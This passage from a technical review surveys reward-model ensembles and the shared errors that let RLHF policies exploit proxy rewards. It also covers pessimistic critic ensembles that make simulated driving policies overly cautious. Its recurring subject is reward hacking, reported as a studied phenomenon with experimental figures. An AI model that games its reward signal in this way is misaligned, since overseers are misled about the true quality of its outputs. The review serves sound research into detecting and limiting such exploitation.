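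A little outside information did help. When the evaluator's prompt included the correct answer for 10% of the problems, accuracy stayed stable through the extended training. With 1%, it slipped only slightly. The policy never saw which problems these were, so empty assurances were risky on every problem. A driving version might give the scorers the outcomes of a small share of simulated merges, such as whether the car behind had to brake hard. It is unknown whether 1% would be enough for driving.

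### Training runs since 2025

Several recent papers include ensembles as a baseline when testing another defence. Their results are mixed, and on the whole less encouraging than Coste's.

Dai, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization*, trained a 7-billion-parameter policy with PPO against ensembles of four reward models. They tested worst-case optimization (WCO) and uncertainty-weighted optimization (UWO) with reward models of three sizes, from 774 million to 2.7 billion parameters. Most of their baselines still showed reward hacking. They attribute the ensembles' trouble to every member overrating answers unlike those in the training data.

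The paper provides some evidence for this. When an answer contained only words that were plausible given the reward model's training data, the proxy agreed with the gold model on 75.9% of comparisons. When an answer contained at least one implausible word, agreement dropped to 58.1%, and such answers became more common as training went on. This shows that a reward model is much less reliable on answers unlike its training data, but not directly that four reward models err on the same answers.

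Caution can also reduce the gains from training. *Coste's* ensembles matched or beat a single reward model at every KL penalty, but *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) reports that ensembles did worse in runs with a 0.5-billion-parameter policy, five seeds and no KL penalty. The best gold improvement at any point in training was 1.27 for GRPO with one reward model and 1.20 for PPO, compared with 1.00 for a UWO ensemble and 0.94 for the mean. The ensembles also peaked at a KL divergence of 33 to 36, slightly before GRPO's 39, so their lower peaks were not offset by letting the policy move further before its gold score fell.

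*Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ono, Ackermann and colleagues, 2026) shows most clearly when an ensemble helps. It compares one reward model with a UWO ensemble of three smaller models that have a similar total size. The policies learned either to summarise Reddit posts or to follow the general instructions in the AlpacaFarm benchmark. The table shows the percentage of answers that a stronger model preferred to a human-written reference answer.

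| Task | Policy | Before training | One reward model | UWO, three smaller models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries | Pythia 1B | 15.7 | 21.0 | 6.1 |
| Summaries | Qwen2.5 1.5B | 27.3 | 66.9 | 59.6 |
| Summaries | Pythia 2.8B | 25.2 | 63.6 | 38.1 |
| Summaries | Qwen2.5 3B | 35.6 | 89.9 | 81.8 |
| Instructions | Qwen2.5 1.5B | 37.8 | 26.9 | 38.3 |
| Instructions | Qwen2.5 3B | 47.9 | 42.3 | 46.9 |

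On summarization, training against one reward model improved every policy, and using the ensemble instead lowered their scores by 7 to 26 points. On instruction following, training against one reward model made both policies worse than they were at the start. The ensemble prevented most or all of that damage, but the policies still ended up only about where they started.

Four of the six ensemble figures come from a single run, so the exact gaps are uncertain. Splitting a fixed budget among three reward models also makes each one weaker, whereas Coste and colleagues compared five models with one model, all of the same size. The weaker reward models do not seem to fully explain the ensemble's poor results, since Ono and colleagues found that it still did poorly on the Pythia 1B summaries with larger ones. They also tuned every method, including the ensemble, on the win rate they report.

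*UMM-RM* (Fu and Xue, 2025) reports more favourable results from four reward models trained with different seeds. On a test of helpfulness preferences, a single model picked the better answer 44.6% of the time, while ensembles using the mean, WCO or UWO all reached about 55%. The gain is large, but the single model scored below the 50% expected from random guessing.

Their own method trains eight versions of some of the network's layers together, then averages the weights into a single reward model. During PPO, using this merged model generally led to higher gold scores than using the three ensembles. But the gold model was trained on the same preference data, so it may have missed errors that all the models shared.

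Rankings of defences do not carry over well from one paper to the next, and researchers who propose a new defence have an interest in showing that it beats the baselines. Dai and colleagues' method gave the best results in their experiments, but in Ono's it did worse than ordinary training with one reward model on summaries written by the two larger policies. The data, the reward models and the length of training seem to matter at least as much as the choice of defence.

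### Light and heavy optimisation

How hard the policy pushes on the reward accounts for some of the disagreement. In best-of-n sampling, the KL divergence from the original policy is at most about

log n − (n − 1)/n.

The KL divergence between best-of-n sampling and the original policy is 2.5 for n = 32 and only 8.4 for n = 12,500. The GRPO and PPO runs without a KL penalty reached 27 to 39 before their gold scores peaked. Best-of-n can only choose among answers that the original policy would write anyway, and these tend to resemble the ones in the reward models' training data. Ensembles have had some of their best results with best-of-n. A driving policy that trains for millions of steps is presumably closer to the PPO case.

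Even under light optimisation, the improvement can be modest. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (Afrin and Shihab, 2026) tested every possible panel of one to five models, drawn from five existing reward models, on maths problems. A small language model wrote 32 solutions to each of 120 test problems, and 44 of the problems had at least one correct solution. The reward model that had performed best on separate data picked a correct solution for 9 of those 44. The mean of all five did so for 12, and both the minimum and an uncertainty penalty did so for 13, a difference that could easily be chance.

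Testing every panel also keeps the result from depending on which reward models happen to be grouped together. On average, a panel of five picked a correct solution 2.8 percentage points more often than a single reward model did (95% interval 0.3 to 5.8). The panel also had clearly less score inflation, the amount by which the chosen solution's score exceeds its true quality. But it still failed to pick a correct solution for about 30 of the 44 problems that had one.

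## Why can all the models be wrong together, and does disagreement reveal it?

Five reward models can all miss the same correct solution because they share some of their error. Averaging the models reduces only the error they don't share. Afrin and Shihab worked out how much risk the shared error leaves and what a designer would need to detect it.

### The error that averaging leaves behind

Treat a model's score for an answer as the answer's true quality plus an error, and split the error of model j into two parts:

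eⱼ = c + uⱼ

The shared error c is the same for every model, and the individual error uⱼ belongs to model j alone. In the earlier ramp example, all five models overrate parking, which is shared error, and only one overrates the tight merge, which is individual error. Both errors vary from answer to answer. Adding the same amount to every answer's score can't change which answer scores highest, so neither term includes that kind of error.

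Let σ² stand for the variance of one model's error across answers. (In the rules for combining scores, σ² meant the spread between models on a single action.) Let ρ be the correlation between two models' errors. If the two parts are independent, ρ is the share of the variance that comes from c. Averaging J models leaves the shared variance ρσ² untouched and divides the individual variance (1 − ρ)σ² by J. The variance of the average error is therefore

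σ² × (1/J + ρ(J − 1)/J).

A panel of J independent models would have a variance of σ²/J. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of models:

J / (1 + (J − 1)ρ).

With five models and a correlation of 0.6, the variance is 0.68σ² and the effective number is 5/3.4, or 1.47. Ten models would reduce the variance to 0.64σ² and a hundred to about 0.60σ². It never falls below 0.6σ², so the effective number never exceeds 1.67. *Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP* (2026) derives the same kind of ceiling for the accuracy of combined models.

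Monteiro Paes and colleagues prove a matching result about the trained policy. Suppose a designer draws n reward models independently from one training process, averages their scores and finds the best policy for that average under a KL penalty. As n grows, the true reward of this policy approaches that of a policy trained on the average of all the reward models the process could produce. The gap shrinks at a rate of 1/√n, so quadrupling the size of the ensemble halves a bound based on this rate.

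If the process is unbiased, its average is the true reward, and the ensemble converges to the best policy. But if every training run tends to overrate parking by two points, the average does too, and a larger ensemble converges to a policy with that bias. The theorem also guarantees little for small ensembles, because its proof multiplies the rate by a constant that could be as large as exp(2/β)/β for rewards between −1 and 1. That is about 7 when the KL penalty β is 1 and about 5 billion when β is 0.1.

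### What disagreement measures

Disagreement here means the variance of the models' scores, which UWO subtracts. Shared error moves every score by the same amount, so it drops out. If the models' scores have a common zero, the expected disagreement is

σ² × (1 − ρ)(J − 1)/J.

For five models that each have error variance σ², the expected disagreement, measured as the variance of their scores around their mean, falls from 0.8σ² when their errors are uncorrelated to 0.32σ² when the correlation between each pair is 0.6. Over the same range, the variance of their average error rises from 0.2σ² to 0.68σ².

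| Correlation ρ | Effective number of five models | Variance of the average error | Expected disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.00 | 0.20σ² | 0.80σ² |
| 0.3 | 2.27 | 0.44σ² | 0.56σ² |
| 0.6 | 1.47 | 0.68σ² | 0.32σ² |
| 0.9 | 1.09 | 0.92σ² | 0.08σ² |

The last two columns always add up to σ², so for models with a given size of error, the more they agree, the riskier their average is. UWO's penalty therefore shrinks as the risk grows. With λ = 0.5, it would subtract 0.4σ² from a typical score when the five models err independently, but only 0.16σ² when the correlation between their errors is 0.6. A designer who knew σ² could subtract the disagreement from it to find the average's risk, but measuring σ², the size of a model's errors, requires knowing the true quality.

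Disagreement can still be a useful sign that a policy has moved away from familiar outputs. Eisenstein and colleagues found that reward models' rankings of the same answers diverged during reinforcement learning on Reddit summaries, especially when the KL penalty was weak or the models came from different pre-training runs. In best-of-n sampling, reward models that shared a pre-training run with the model selecting the answers scored those answers higher than other reward models did. An ensemble from one pre-trained network can therefore miss a problem that a more varied ensemble would detect.

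Disagreement might also help a designer decide what to train on next. In a small pilot, Afrin and Shihab chose training prompts by how much the reward models disagreed, and compared the resulting policy with one trained on random prompts. A separate reward model scored the first policy 0.023 higher on average, but with only three training seeds the 95% interval ran from −0.023 to 0.069.

### Why the scores alone can't settle it

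In August 2026, Afrin and Shihab proved that no analysis of the models' scores can identify the shared error without further assumptions. In their proof, each score is the answer's true quality plus the model's error. If h is any function that averages zero over the candidate answers, adding h to the true quality of each answer and subtracting it from every model's error leaves every score the same.

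Suppose all five models score merging 2 and waiting 1, and the policy chooses each action half the time. These scores might be correct, or merging might really be worth 1 and waiting 2, with every model overrating merging by a point and underrating waiting by a point. (In the second case, h is −1 for merging and +1 for waiting.) The mean, the minimum and the disagreement are the same in both cases, but the better action changes. A different aggregation rule wouldn't help, because it would receive the same five scores either way.

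We can get around the limit by bringing in information from outside the panel or by assuming something about the structure of the errors. Logic can supply a small amount of outside information without any human labels. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, gave pairs of language models two opposite claims, for instance that 61 is less than 72 and that it is more. If both models accept both claims, they must share an error, and a checker can tell this without knowing which claim is true. The rate at which this happens is a lower bound on the rate of shared error.

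The minimum error rate that contradictions certify can be far below the real rate. If both models accept the false claim and reject the true one, their answers are consistent, just as they would be if both models were right. On three of the datasets, typically 8–37% of the claims that two models both accepted were false, depending on the dataset, but the contradictions could certify only 2–11%. A driving version might ask each scorer whether a gap is safe and, separately, whether it is dangerous. This would catch scorers that answer yes to both, but not scorers that consistently call a short gap safe.

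The models' internal activations hold more information than their verdicts. Gorbett and colleagues trained a detector on these activations to pick out shared errors among claims that two models accepted. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, it reached 0.82 on familiar datasets but only 0.64 to 0.66 on new ones. The detector also needed labelled examples of shared errors for training.

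### How much error a search can exploit

The variance describes an average answer, but a search picks the answer with the highest score, which is more likely than most to have a large positive error. Afrin and Shihab bound this effect for K candidates, where v is the variance of the panel's average error. They assume that large errors are no more common than under a Gaussian distribution with that variance. For any positive number t, the expected value of the largest of K errors is then at most

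(log K)/t + tv/2.

The tightest bound comes from t = √(2 log K / v), which gives

√(2v log K).

Apart from any constant offset in the scores, the chosen answer's score exceeds its true quality by at most this amount on average. The chosen answer's true quality is below the best candidate's by at most twice this amount.

If σ is 1 and there are 32 candidates, the limit on the overstatement is 2.63 for one model and 2.17 for five models with a correlation of 0.6. An unlimited number of such models would lower it only to 2.04, whereas five independent models would lower it to 1.18. With 12,500 candidates, the limit for the five correlated models rises to 3.58. For best-of-n sampling, log K is about one more than the upper bound on the KL divergence, so the limit grows roughly in line with d, the distance that Gao and colleagues used in the gold-model experiments.

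These are upper limits, and the one on lost quality is loose. In simulations with Gaussian errors, the overstatement never exceeded 56% of its limit, and the quality loss never exceeded 12% of its limit.

The proof is harder to apply to reinforcement learning than to best-of-n sampling. It extends to a search that adapts to earlier scores, but only if the models' errors, given the results so far, still average zero and have no fatter tails than before. This condition is likely to fail in reinforcement learning, because a policy trained for many rounds moves towards answers that the models overrate.

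### Checking a panel against outside judges

Any estimate of shared error needs an outside measure of quality, which Afrin and Shihab call an anchor. Researchers often use another learned model as the anchor, and it also makes errors. They estimate the panel's errors by subtracting the anchor's score from every model's score, so an error in the anchor appears in all the estimates and looks exactly like shared error. If the anchor's error has variance τ² and is independent of the panel's errors, the estimated variance of the panel's average error is too high by τ², while the disagreement among the panel's models doesn't change.

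A second anchor can correct this. For each answer, an evaluator can measure the panel's error against each anchor separately, subtract the average error for that anchor, and multiply the two results. When the anchors' errors are independent of each other and of the panel's, they cancel out over many answers, and the average product gives the true variance of the panel's error. In a simulation where that variance was 0.625 and each anchor's error had a variance of 1, the estimate was 1.626 with one anchor and 0.623 with two.

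Independent anchors are hard to find in practice. Afrin and Shihab compared two reward models, one based on Llama and one on Mistral. The correlation between the models' rankings was 0.42 on grade-school maths but −0.21 on open-ended prompts, where the models tended to rank answers in opposite orders. Driving may offer better anchors. For example, a simulator's collision record and a passenger's rating of the ride would probably go wrong for different reasons, but they would first have to measure the same kind of quality.

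They found little independence when they audited real reward models. A panel of four models from three families (DeBERTa, Gemma and Mistral) had an effective number of 1.56 on answers from one small language model and 1.49 on answers from another. When the panel chose the best of 32 answers, it overstated the chosen answer's quality by 0.80 and 0.69, while a single reward model overstated it by 1.19 and 1.27. Using the panel did less to narrow the quality gap between the chosen answer and the best candidate, which fell from 1.80 to 1.62 and from 1.72 to 1.45. These figures rely on a single Llama-based anchor, whose errors may have made the effective numbers look too low.

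They also tried to turn the two-anchor method into a guarantee for maths problems, using exact answers as one anchor and a reward model as the other. The guarantee was valid but useless in all 855 combinations of panel, rule and search size. With 80 pairs of answers, the allowance for sampling error was about 0.61, while the median estimate of the variance was 0.017. Shrinking the allowance to that scale would take about 100,000 pairs. A driving simulator might be able to produce that many, but getting them from human ratings would be much harder.

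### What makes models err differently

Choosing models from different companies might reduce shared error. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) tested a panel of nine language models from seven families. For 1,000 pairs of sentences, each model judged whether the second sentence followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. The majority view of 100 people served as the correct answer.

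The average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.39, which made the nine judges equivalent to 2.18 independent ones. Adding more judges of the same kind could raise that number only to about 2.6. A majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single judge and the 94% that nine independent judges would have reached. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, compared with about 0.02% if their errors had been independent.

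Ambiguous sentences may account for some of these errors, but the effective number was still only 2.67 on items where at least 80% of people agreed. It was 1.99 when the judges compared two answers to the same prompt, a task much closer to a reward model's. Mixing model families did not help much. Errors correlated at about 0.44 within a family and 0.39 across families, and the three most correlated pairs all came from different companies. Kohli also tried weighting the judges by accuracy and estimating their error rates from their votes. Neither method closed more than 11% of the gap to independent voting.

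More accurate models tend to share more of their errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 349 language models on about 12,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 42% of the time, against 13% for random choices. Some agreement above chance is expected, because some wrong answers are more tempting than others, but agreement also differed clearly between pairs of models. Sharing a company or an architecture each raised it by about seven percentage points, and it was higher between accurate models even after allowing for both. Replacing the judges in a panel with newer and better ones may therefore reduce the number of errors without making the remaining ones more independent.

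The average correlation can also make a panel look safer than it is. In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026), all 67 models failed on the same 17 of 330 maths problems, or 5.2%. A statistical model fitted to the correlation between every pair predicted that all of them would fail on about 2.3%. The measured rate is uncertain because it rests on only 17 problems, but its whole interval (3.0% to 8.1%) is above the prediction, so pairwise correlations evidently don't determine how often every model fails at once.

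A more independent model may not be worth having if it is less accurate. If two models wrongly accept false claims at rates p₁ and p₂, Gorbett and colleagues give the rate at which both accept the same false claim as

p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)).

Replacing a model with a less correlated one may barely reduce shared errors if the replacement is less accurate. Two models that are each wrong 10% of the time, with a correlation of 0.3 between their errors, accept the same false claim 3.7% of the time. Replacing one with a model that is wrong 15% of the time, and lowering the correlation to 0.2, only reduces that rate to 3.6%. In measurements on 15 open models, the benefit of lower correlation was small or absent. The measurements used probes, which are simple classifiers that read a verdict from a model's activations. With one type of probe, pairing models from different families cut the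 correlation from 0.36 to 0.26 but reduced shared false acceptance only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type, the correlation also fell, but shared false acceptance rose from 8.4% to 8.9%.

Pre-training leaves differences between reward models that an ensemble could use. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) trained reward models from Llama and Gemma on identical preference data with identical settings. They then had the models score one-word answers to a question about the greatest thing ever. The Llama-based models gave relatively higher scores to words about individual achievement and freedom, and the Gemma-based models to words about love and relationships. The gap was similar with a separate set of preference data. Training on more comparisons narrowed it, and about 100,000 mostly removed it, although Qwen-based reward models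 still differed from both at that point.

More preference data can help an ensemble by correcting biases from pre-training, but it may also pull the models towards the same mistakes in the human judgements. For example, more ratings from people who never watched the ramp could make the models agree more closely on a score for parking there that is too high.

In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, Tieman and Markou (2026) looked for differences in how models produce their text. They compressed two models' answers to the same prompt both together and separately. Compressing them together saves more space when the answers share more structure. They repeated the measurement on shuffled text to correct for length and for how often each character code appears.

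Across 38 models and ten benchmarks, pairs with less shared structure gave the same wrong answer less often, even after controlling for accuracy and similarity of meaning. The average correlation was a modest −0.22. With structure held fixed, differences in meaning did not predict fewer shared wrong answers. Five-model panels chosen by the structural measure gave about 10% fewer wrong answers by majority vote than equally capable panels, but no policy was trained against any of them.

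A driving panel could probably combine more varied methods than a group of language models. A neural network trained on human ratings and a formula that calculates time to collision from speeds and distances should make quite different mistakes about a merge, unless both rely on the same faulty estimate of a lorry's speed.

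## What happens when a driving policy trusts its lowest value estimate?

Many standard algorithms train two or more critics to predict the same return and then use the lowest prediction. This is WCO applied to critics instead of reward models. It stops a policy from pursuing actions because their values are overestimated, but it also lowers the estimate for every action whose value is uncertain. In traffic, this can favor waiting, which is often the action with the most certain value.

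### Why critics overrate actions

Each critic in this section outputs Q(s, a), an estimate of the return from taking action a in state s and following the policy afterwards. Suppose merging and waiting are both truly worth 1.0, and the critic's error on each is independently +0.5 or −0.5 with equal probability. The errors average zero, but the higher of the two estimates is 1.5 three times out of four, and 0.5 only when both errors are negative, so it averages 1.25. If the policy picks the action with the higher estimate, that estimate is therefore 0.25 too high on average.

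The excess then spreads from state to state, because a critic learns largely from its own predictions. After each recorded step, training moves Q(s, a) towards the target

y = r + γQ(s′, a′)

where r is the reward, s′ is the next state and a′ is the policy's action there. Building one estimate on another in this way is called bootstrapping. If choosing the best-looking action adds 0.1 to the next state's estimate every time, a bias of b becomes γ(b + 0.1) after an update. At γ = 0.99 it passes 6 after 100 rounds and settles at 9.9, which is far more than the merge is worth.

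Fujimoto, van Hoof and Meger (2018), in *Addressing Function Approximation Error in Actor-Critic Methods*, showed that overestimation also occurs when a policy network chooses actions without explicitly taking a maximum. Training shifts the network towards actions that the critic scores higher. A small step guided by the critic raises its estimate at least as much as a step guided by the true values would, but raises the true value no more. The estimate therefore ends up too high unless it was too low to begin with. In two simulated tasks, one with a hopping robot and one with a walking robot, they compared a critic's predictions with the returns from 1,000 episodes and found clear overestimation.

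### The lower of two estimates

Their remedy is clipped double Q-learning, the main part of an algorithm called TD3. It trains two critics towards the same target:

y = r + γ min(Q₁(s′, a′), Q₂(s′, a′))

The estimates on the right come from slowly updated copies of the critics, which keeps the target from changing abruptly. TD3 also updates the policy once for every two critic updates and adds a little noise to a′ so that the policy can't exploit a narrow peak in the estimates.

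An older method uses one critic to score the action that the other rates highest, without taking a minimum. Fujimoto and colleagues found that this reduced overestimation but did not remove it. Both critics learn from the same stored experience and each other's estimates, so their errors are related, and in some states the second critic gives the higher score. Taking the minimum at least prevents the second score from raising the estimate.

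Taking the minimum made a large difference on some tasks. When Fujimoto and colleagues removed it from TD3, the average return fell from 4,185 to 850 for a four-legged robot and from 4,565 to 2,579 for a walking robot. A running robot did slightly better without it (9,793 compared with 9,533).

They accept that the minimum can cause underestimation but consider this far preferable to overestimation, because a policy avoids underrated actions and so does not spread their errors. They also expect policy updates to be safer because the minimum favours states with more certain values. This argument is reasonable for a robot that has to keep moving to get any reward, but a car on a ramp can avoid an underrated merge by staying where it is.

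### Penalising disagreement as well

With more than two critics, a designer can take the minimum of all of them, take the minimum of a random few, or subtract a measure of their disagreement. Soffair and Katz (2026), in *Reducing Overestimation by Measuring Critic Disagreement in Multi-Critics Architectures*, a paper from the AAMAS conference on autonomous agents, combine the minimum with a penalty:

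y = r + γ(Q_min − ασ_Q)

σ_Q is the standard deviation of the critics' estimates, and α sets the size of the penalty. The policy trains on the critics' average.

They tested the method on six simulated robot tasks, with five training seeds each. Adding the penalty to TD3 raised returns by an average of 18.5% at α = 0.2 and 9.0% at α = 1. Adding it to soft actor-critic (SAC), which also rewards the policy for varying its actions, raised them by 18.8% and 14.0%. Some returns fell sharply, however. With SAC and α = 1, the four-legged robot's return dropped from about 6,300 to 3,600. All four SAC settings passed the significance test, but with TD3 only α = 0.1 did.

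The penalty also helped with fixed datasets. Its best average gain over a version of TD3 that partly imitates the recorded actions was 11.8% on data from untrained policies (α = 1), 4.3% on data from half-trained ones (α = 0.1) and 6.5% on expert data (α = 0.5). Soffair and Katz recommend larger penalties for noisier data, but the best α did not fall steadily as the data improved. None of the tasks involved driving.

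This method can't correct excessive caution, because its target is never higher than the plain minimum. With two critics, the minimum already equals the mean minus one standard deviation (dividing by K), so α = 0.2 means subtracting 1.2 standard deviations instead of 1. Soffair and Katz also observe that critics trained this way disagree less, which they take as support for the method, but this support is weak because all the critics train towards the same lowered target and may still share errors.

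### Learning from recorded driving

Pessimism matters even more in offline reinforcement learning, where a policy learns only from driving logs. If no recorded driver took a certain kind of gap in traffic, the critic has to extrapolate the value of taking it from other data, and no new experience corrects the estimate if it is wrong.

Conservative Q-learning (CQL) handles this with an extra term in the critic's loss. A common form is

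prediction error + α × (average Q of the policy's actions − Q of the recorded action)

Minimising this loss lowers the values of actions the policy is likely to choose and raises the value of what the driver did. *Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2020) reports final returns that were often two to five times those of the best earlier methods. It proves that the method gives a lower bound on the policy's value in simple settings, but leaves rigorous analysis of deep networks to later work. *From Imitation to Optimization* (2025) applies CQL to driving, where policies that only imitated recorded drivers failed in closed-loop tests as small errors accumulated.

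The right amount of pessimism depends on the data. *ACL-QL* (2024) found that a strong CQL penalty (α = 20) raised returns on expert data but lowered them on random data. It proposes learning the penalty's strength within a chosen range. Soffair and Katz's disagreement penalty, however, worked best at full strength on random data. The results probably differ because CQL pulls the policy towards the recorded actions, which helps only if they were good, while a disagreement penalty does not directly favour them.

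Shi, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving with Safety and Exploration Enhancement*, say that offline methods such as BCQ, which keeps the policy close to recorded actions, generally produce "rather conservative policies". They added learnable noise to make the policy consider a wider range of actions, and this version outperformed the existing offline methods in highway and parking simulations.

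A critic can also be too confident about a manoeuvre that appears often in the logs. Selim, Cipriani and Johansson (2026), in *Beyond Policy Support*, score each planned path by the mean of several critics minus a multiple of their standard deviation. They argue that this isn't enough in interactive traffic, because the car's own path may be common in the data while its combination with other vehicles' paths is rare. For example, many recorded drivers may have merged at a given point on a ramp, but few while a lorry held its speed in the near lane.

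To detect this, they train one classifier to tell recorded combinations of paths from combinations that contain the policy's path, and another that sees only the car's own path. Subtracting the second score from the first leaves a measure of how well the planned path fits the recorded traffic. If T is the recorded movement of the surrounding traffic, an ideal pair of classifiers recovers

log [ P(T given the recorded path) ÷ P(T given the planned path) ].

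Selim and colleagues report better performance in scenarios that depend heavily on interaction, in two simulated benchmarks and on a real truck.

However, this measure might also discourage some good merges. Suppose the recorded car waited and the driver behind held their speed, as 90% of drivers do when a car waits. If only 20% hold their speed when a car merges, because the rest make room, the merge gets a penalty of log(0.9/0.2), or about 1.5. The penalty is large because other drivers would have responded to the merge, but on a busy ramp, merging may depend on that response.

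### The car that keeps waiting

If the critics' errors are independent and Gaussian with mean zero, the lowest of five estimates is, on average, 1.16 standard deviations below the true value. Suppose merging is truly worth 1.0 and the critics' estimates of it have a standard deviation of 0.8, while waiting is truly worth 0.5 and the estimates of it have a standard deviation of 0.1.

| Rule | Merging | Waiting | Choice |
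|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 1.00 | 0.50 | Merge |
| Minimum of two critics | 0.55 | 0.44 | Merge |
| Minimum of five critics | 0.07 | 0.38 | Wait |
| Minimum of ten critics | −0.23 | 0.35 | Wait |

These are averages, so a particular set of five critics might still favour the merge. When the car uses the lowest of five estimates, it waits even though every critic is right on average and merging is worth twice as much. The number of critics therefore implicitly sets how cautious the car is. The effect is weaker when critics share errors, because their estimates then lie closer together. With a correlation of 0.6 between the errors, the lowest of five estimates averages about 0.41 for merging and 0.43 for waiting, which is almost a tie.

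A second later, the car may meet a similar gap, which the same networks score similarly, so it waits again. Waiting had a value of 0.5 only because the car would eventually merge, and with continued training the critic's estimate for endless waiting should fall. If there is no penalty for waiting, it falls towards zero. With five critics, the minimum value for merging is still slightly positive, so the car would then merge, but with ten it would not. A small penalty for each second of waiting could make the car merge with ten critics too. If the critic is trained on fixed data, that data may not show what happens to a car that waits forever.

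Waiting also prevents the policy from gathering the experience that would make the critics agree. Underrated actions may not spread their errors, as Fujimoto and colleagues argue, but their estimates also don't improve if the car never takes them.

### Unfamiliar traffic and unpredictable traffic

More training data would remove only some of the uncertainty about a merge. It would reduce epistemic uncertainty, which comes from a lack of data, for example if the critics were trained on few cases with lorries at this speed. Aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from chance in the world, would remain. If half of all drivers make room and half don't, even a perfect critic can't predict what the next driver will do.

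*Ensemble Quantile Networks* (Hoel, Wolff and Laine, 2021) estimates uncertainty in traffic separately from uncertainty due to lack of data. Each of ten networks predicts a distribution of returns instead of one average. The spread within the distributions measures the uncertainty in traffic, and the disagreement between the networks' averages measures the lack of data. To keep the networks from agreeing by accident in unfamiliar situations, each one learns from different samples of experience and has a fixed random network added to its output. Training cancels out the random network's effect where there is data, but not elsewhere.

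They tested the method on a simulated 12-metre truck that had to cross an intersection where obstacles hid some of the traffic. If either kind of uncertainty exceeded a limit, the truck stopped before the intersection when it still could. The researchers can change these limits after training. In dense traffic, the results were:

| Limits | Collisions | Average crossing time |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.9% | 32.0 s |
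| Moderate limit on traffic uncertainty | 0.3% | 47.2 s |
| Strict limit on traffic uncertainty | 0.0% | 71.1 s |
| Moderate limits on both kinds | 0.0% | 48.9 s |

Adding a limit on disagreement removed the remaining collisions and took less than two extra seconds. Tightening the limit on traffic uncertainty instead added about 24 seconds. The figures are averages over five training seeds on the same 1,000 test episodes, so a rare kind of collision could easily be missing. The simulated cars also did not react to the truck, so its policy could not learn that some drivers make room.

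Hoel and colleagues also trained policies to be cautious from the start, by maximising the average of only the worst half of possible returns. In sparse traffic, this reduced the collision rate from 10.8% to 0.1% but increased the average crossing time from 15.8 to 24.0 seconds. The truck slowed near the hidden area so that it could still stop. More data would not have made this precaution unnecessary, because a car could appear at any moment.

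Disagreement was most useful in unfamiliar traffic. The truck had trained with crossing cars that drove at up to 15 metres per second, and Hoel and colleagues then raised the maximum to 25. Collisions increased sharply for an ensemble with no limit on disagreement. A strict limit reduced them almost to zero, but more trials ended with the truck still waiting when time ran out. A car that stops because it lacks data on a situation needs training on it, and designers can use disagreement to identify which situations to add.

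### Cars that became too passive

Several other driving papers describe policies that stopped or drove too timidly, but mostly because of the reward. *Fast Long-Term Multi-Scenario Prediction for Maneuver Planning at Unsignalized Intersections* (2024) reports that its policy would have learned to brake to a standstill to prevent collisions if the designers had not added a minimum speed. This minimum is low enough for the car to stop with gentle braking of 1 metre per second squared, which works out at 10 metres per second with 50 metres clear ahead. *Persistent Rule-based Interactive Reinforcement Learning* (2021) also sets a minimum speed, for a simulated car that loses 100 points in a collision, and observes that standing still is an excellent way to avoid collisions.

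In *Adversarial Agent Behavior Learning in Autonomous Driving Using Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Srinivasan, Paras and Bera (2025) first rewarded a highway car for every second it kept moving. The car learned to avoid collisions but became "too conservative". Rewarding acceleration and high speed solved this, although in an early version the reward was too large and the car sped up until it crashed. *An LLM-Explainable DRL Framework for Passenger-Directed Autonomous Driving* (2026) penalises an unnecessary stop as much as it rewards a correct one, to prevent excessive caution.

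Even a perfect critic would not have helped where the rewards themselves made stopping the best choice. Suppose a successful merge earns 1 point, a crash loses 100 and the risk of a crash is 1%. The expected return from merging is 0.99 − 1.00 = −0.01, so a car that can wait without penalty should never merge. Averaging the critics instead of taking the minimum would not change this. Heavy penalties can also make training unstable. Hoel and colleagues warn of numerical problems when rewards differ by orders of magnitude, and *From Imitation to Optimization* keeps its total reward between −1 and 1 for this reason.

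Some methods combine a heavy penalty with pessimistic critics, which makes it harder to tell what caused any excess caution. *Self-Aware Active Learning Enables Continual Improvement in Autonomous Driving* (2026) uses the lowest estimate from an ensemble of critics and assigns a large negative value to any safety violation. *Building reliable sim driving agents by scaling self-play* (2025) warns that a simulated car's value function "can become overly pessimistic" if the car carries on after a collision instead of stopping or disappearing. This pessimism comes from the experience used in training, so it could affect even a single critic.

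An overtaking test comes closest to showing that a conservative critic can make a driving policy fail. In *Bootstrapping Reinforcement Learning with Sub-optimal Policies for Autonomous Driving*, Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2025) placed a car behind two slow vehicles. To escape, it could slow down, move into the space behind the vehicle in the next lane and then overtake. CQL stayed stuck, which the researchers attributed to its conservatism, but so did SAC. SAC usually takes the minimum of two critics, which is also conservative, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of conservatism.

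Zhang and colleagues mainly blame limited exploration, since the car must receive several poor rewards before it reaches the open road. Their discount factor of 0.8 may have added to the problem, because it makes a reward ten steps away count for only 11% of an immediate one. They solved the problem by using a simple rule-based controller to demonstrate the manoeuvre during training.

No driving study appears to have isolated pessimistic critics as the cause of freezing. A clean test would keep the reward, traffic and training data the same, change only the rule for combining the critics, and count both collisions and safe gaps the car refused. Hoel and colleagues came closest when they changed the limit on disagreement in an already trained ensemble and saw more trucks run out of time. But they had programmed the truck to stop when disagreement exceeded the limit, so the result does not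 show that training on the lowest estimate teaches a car to freeze.

### Making critics less pessimistic

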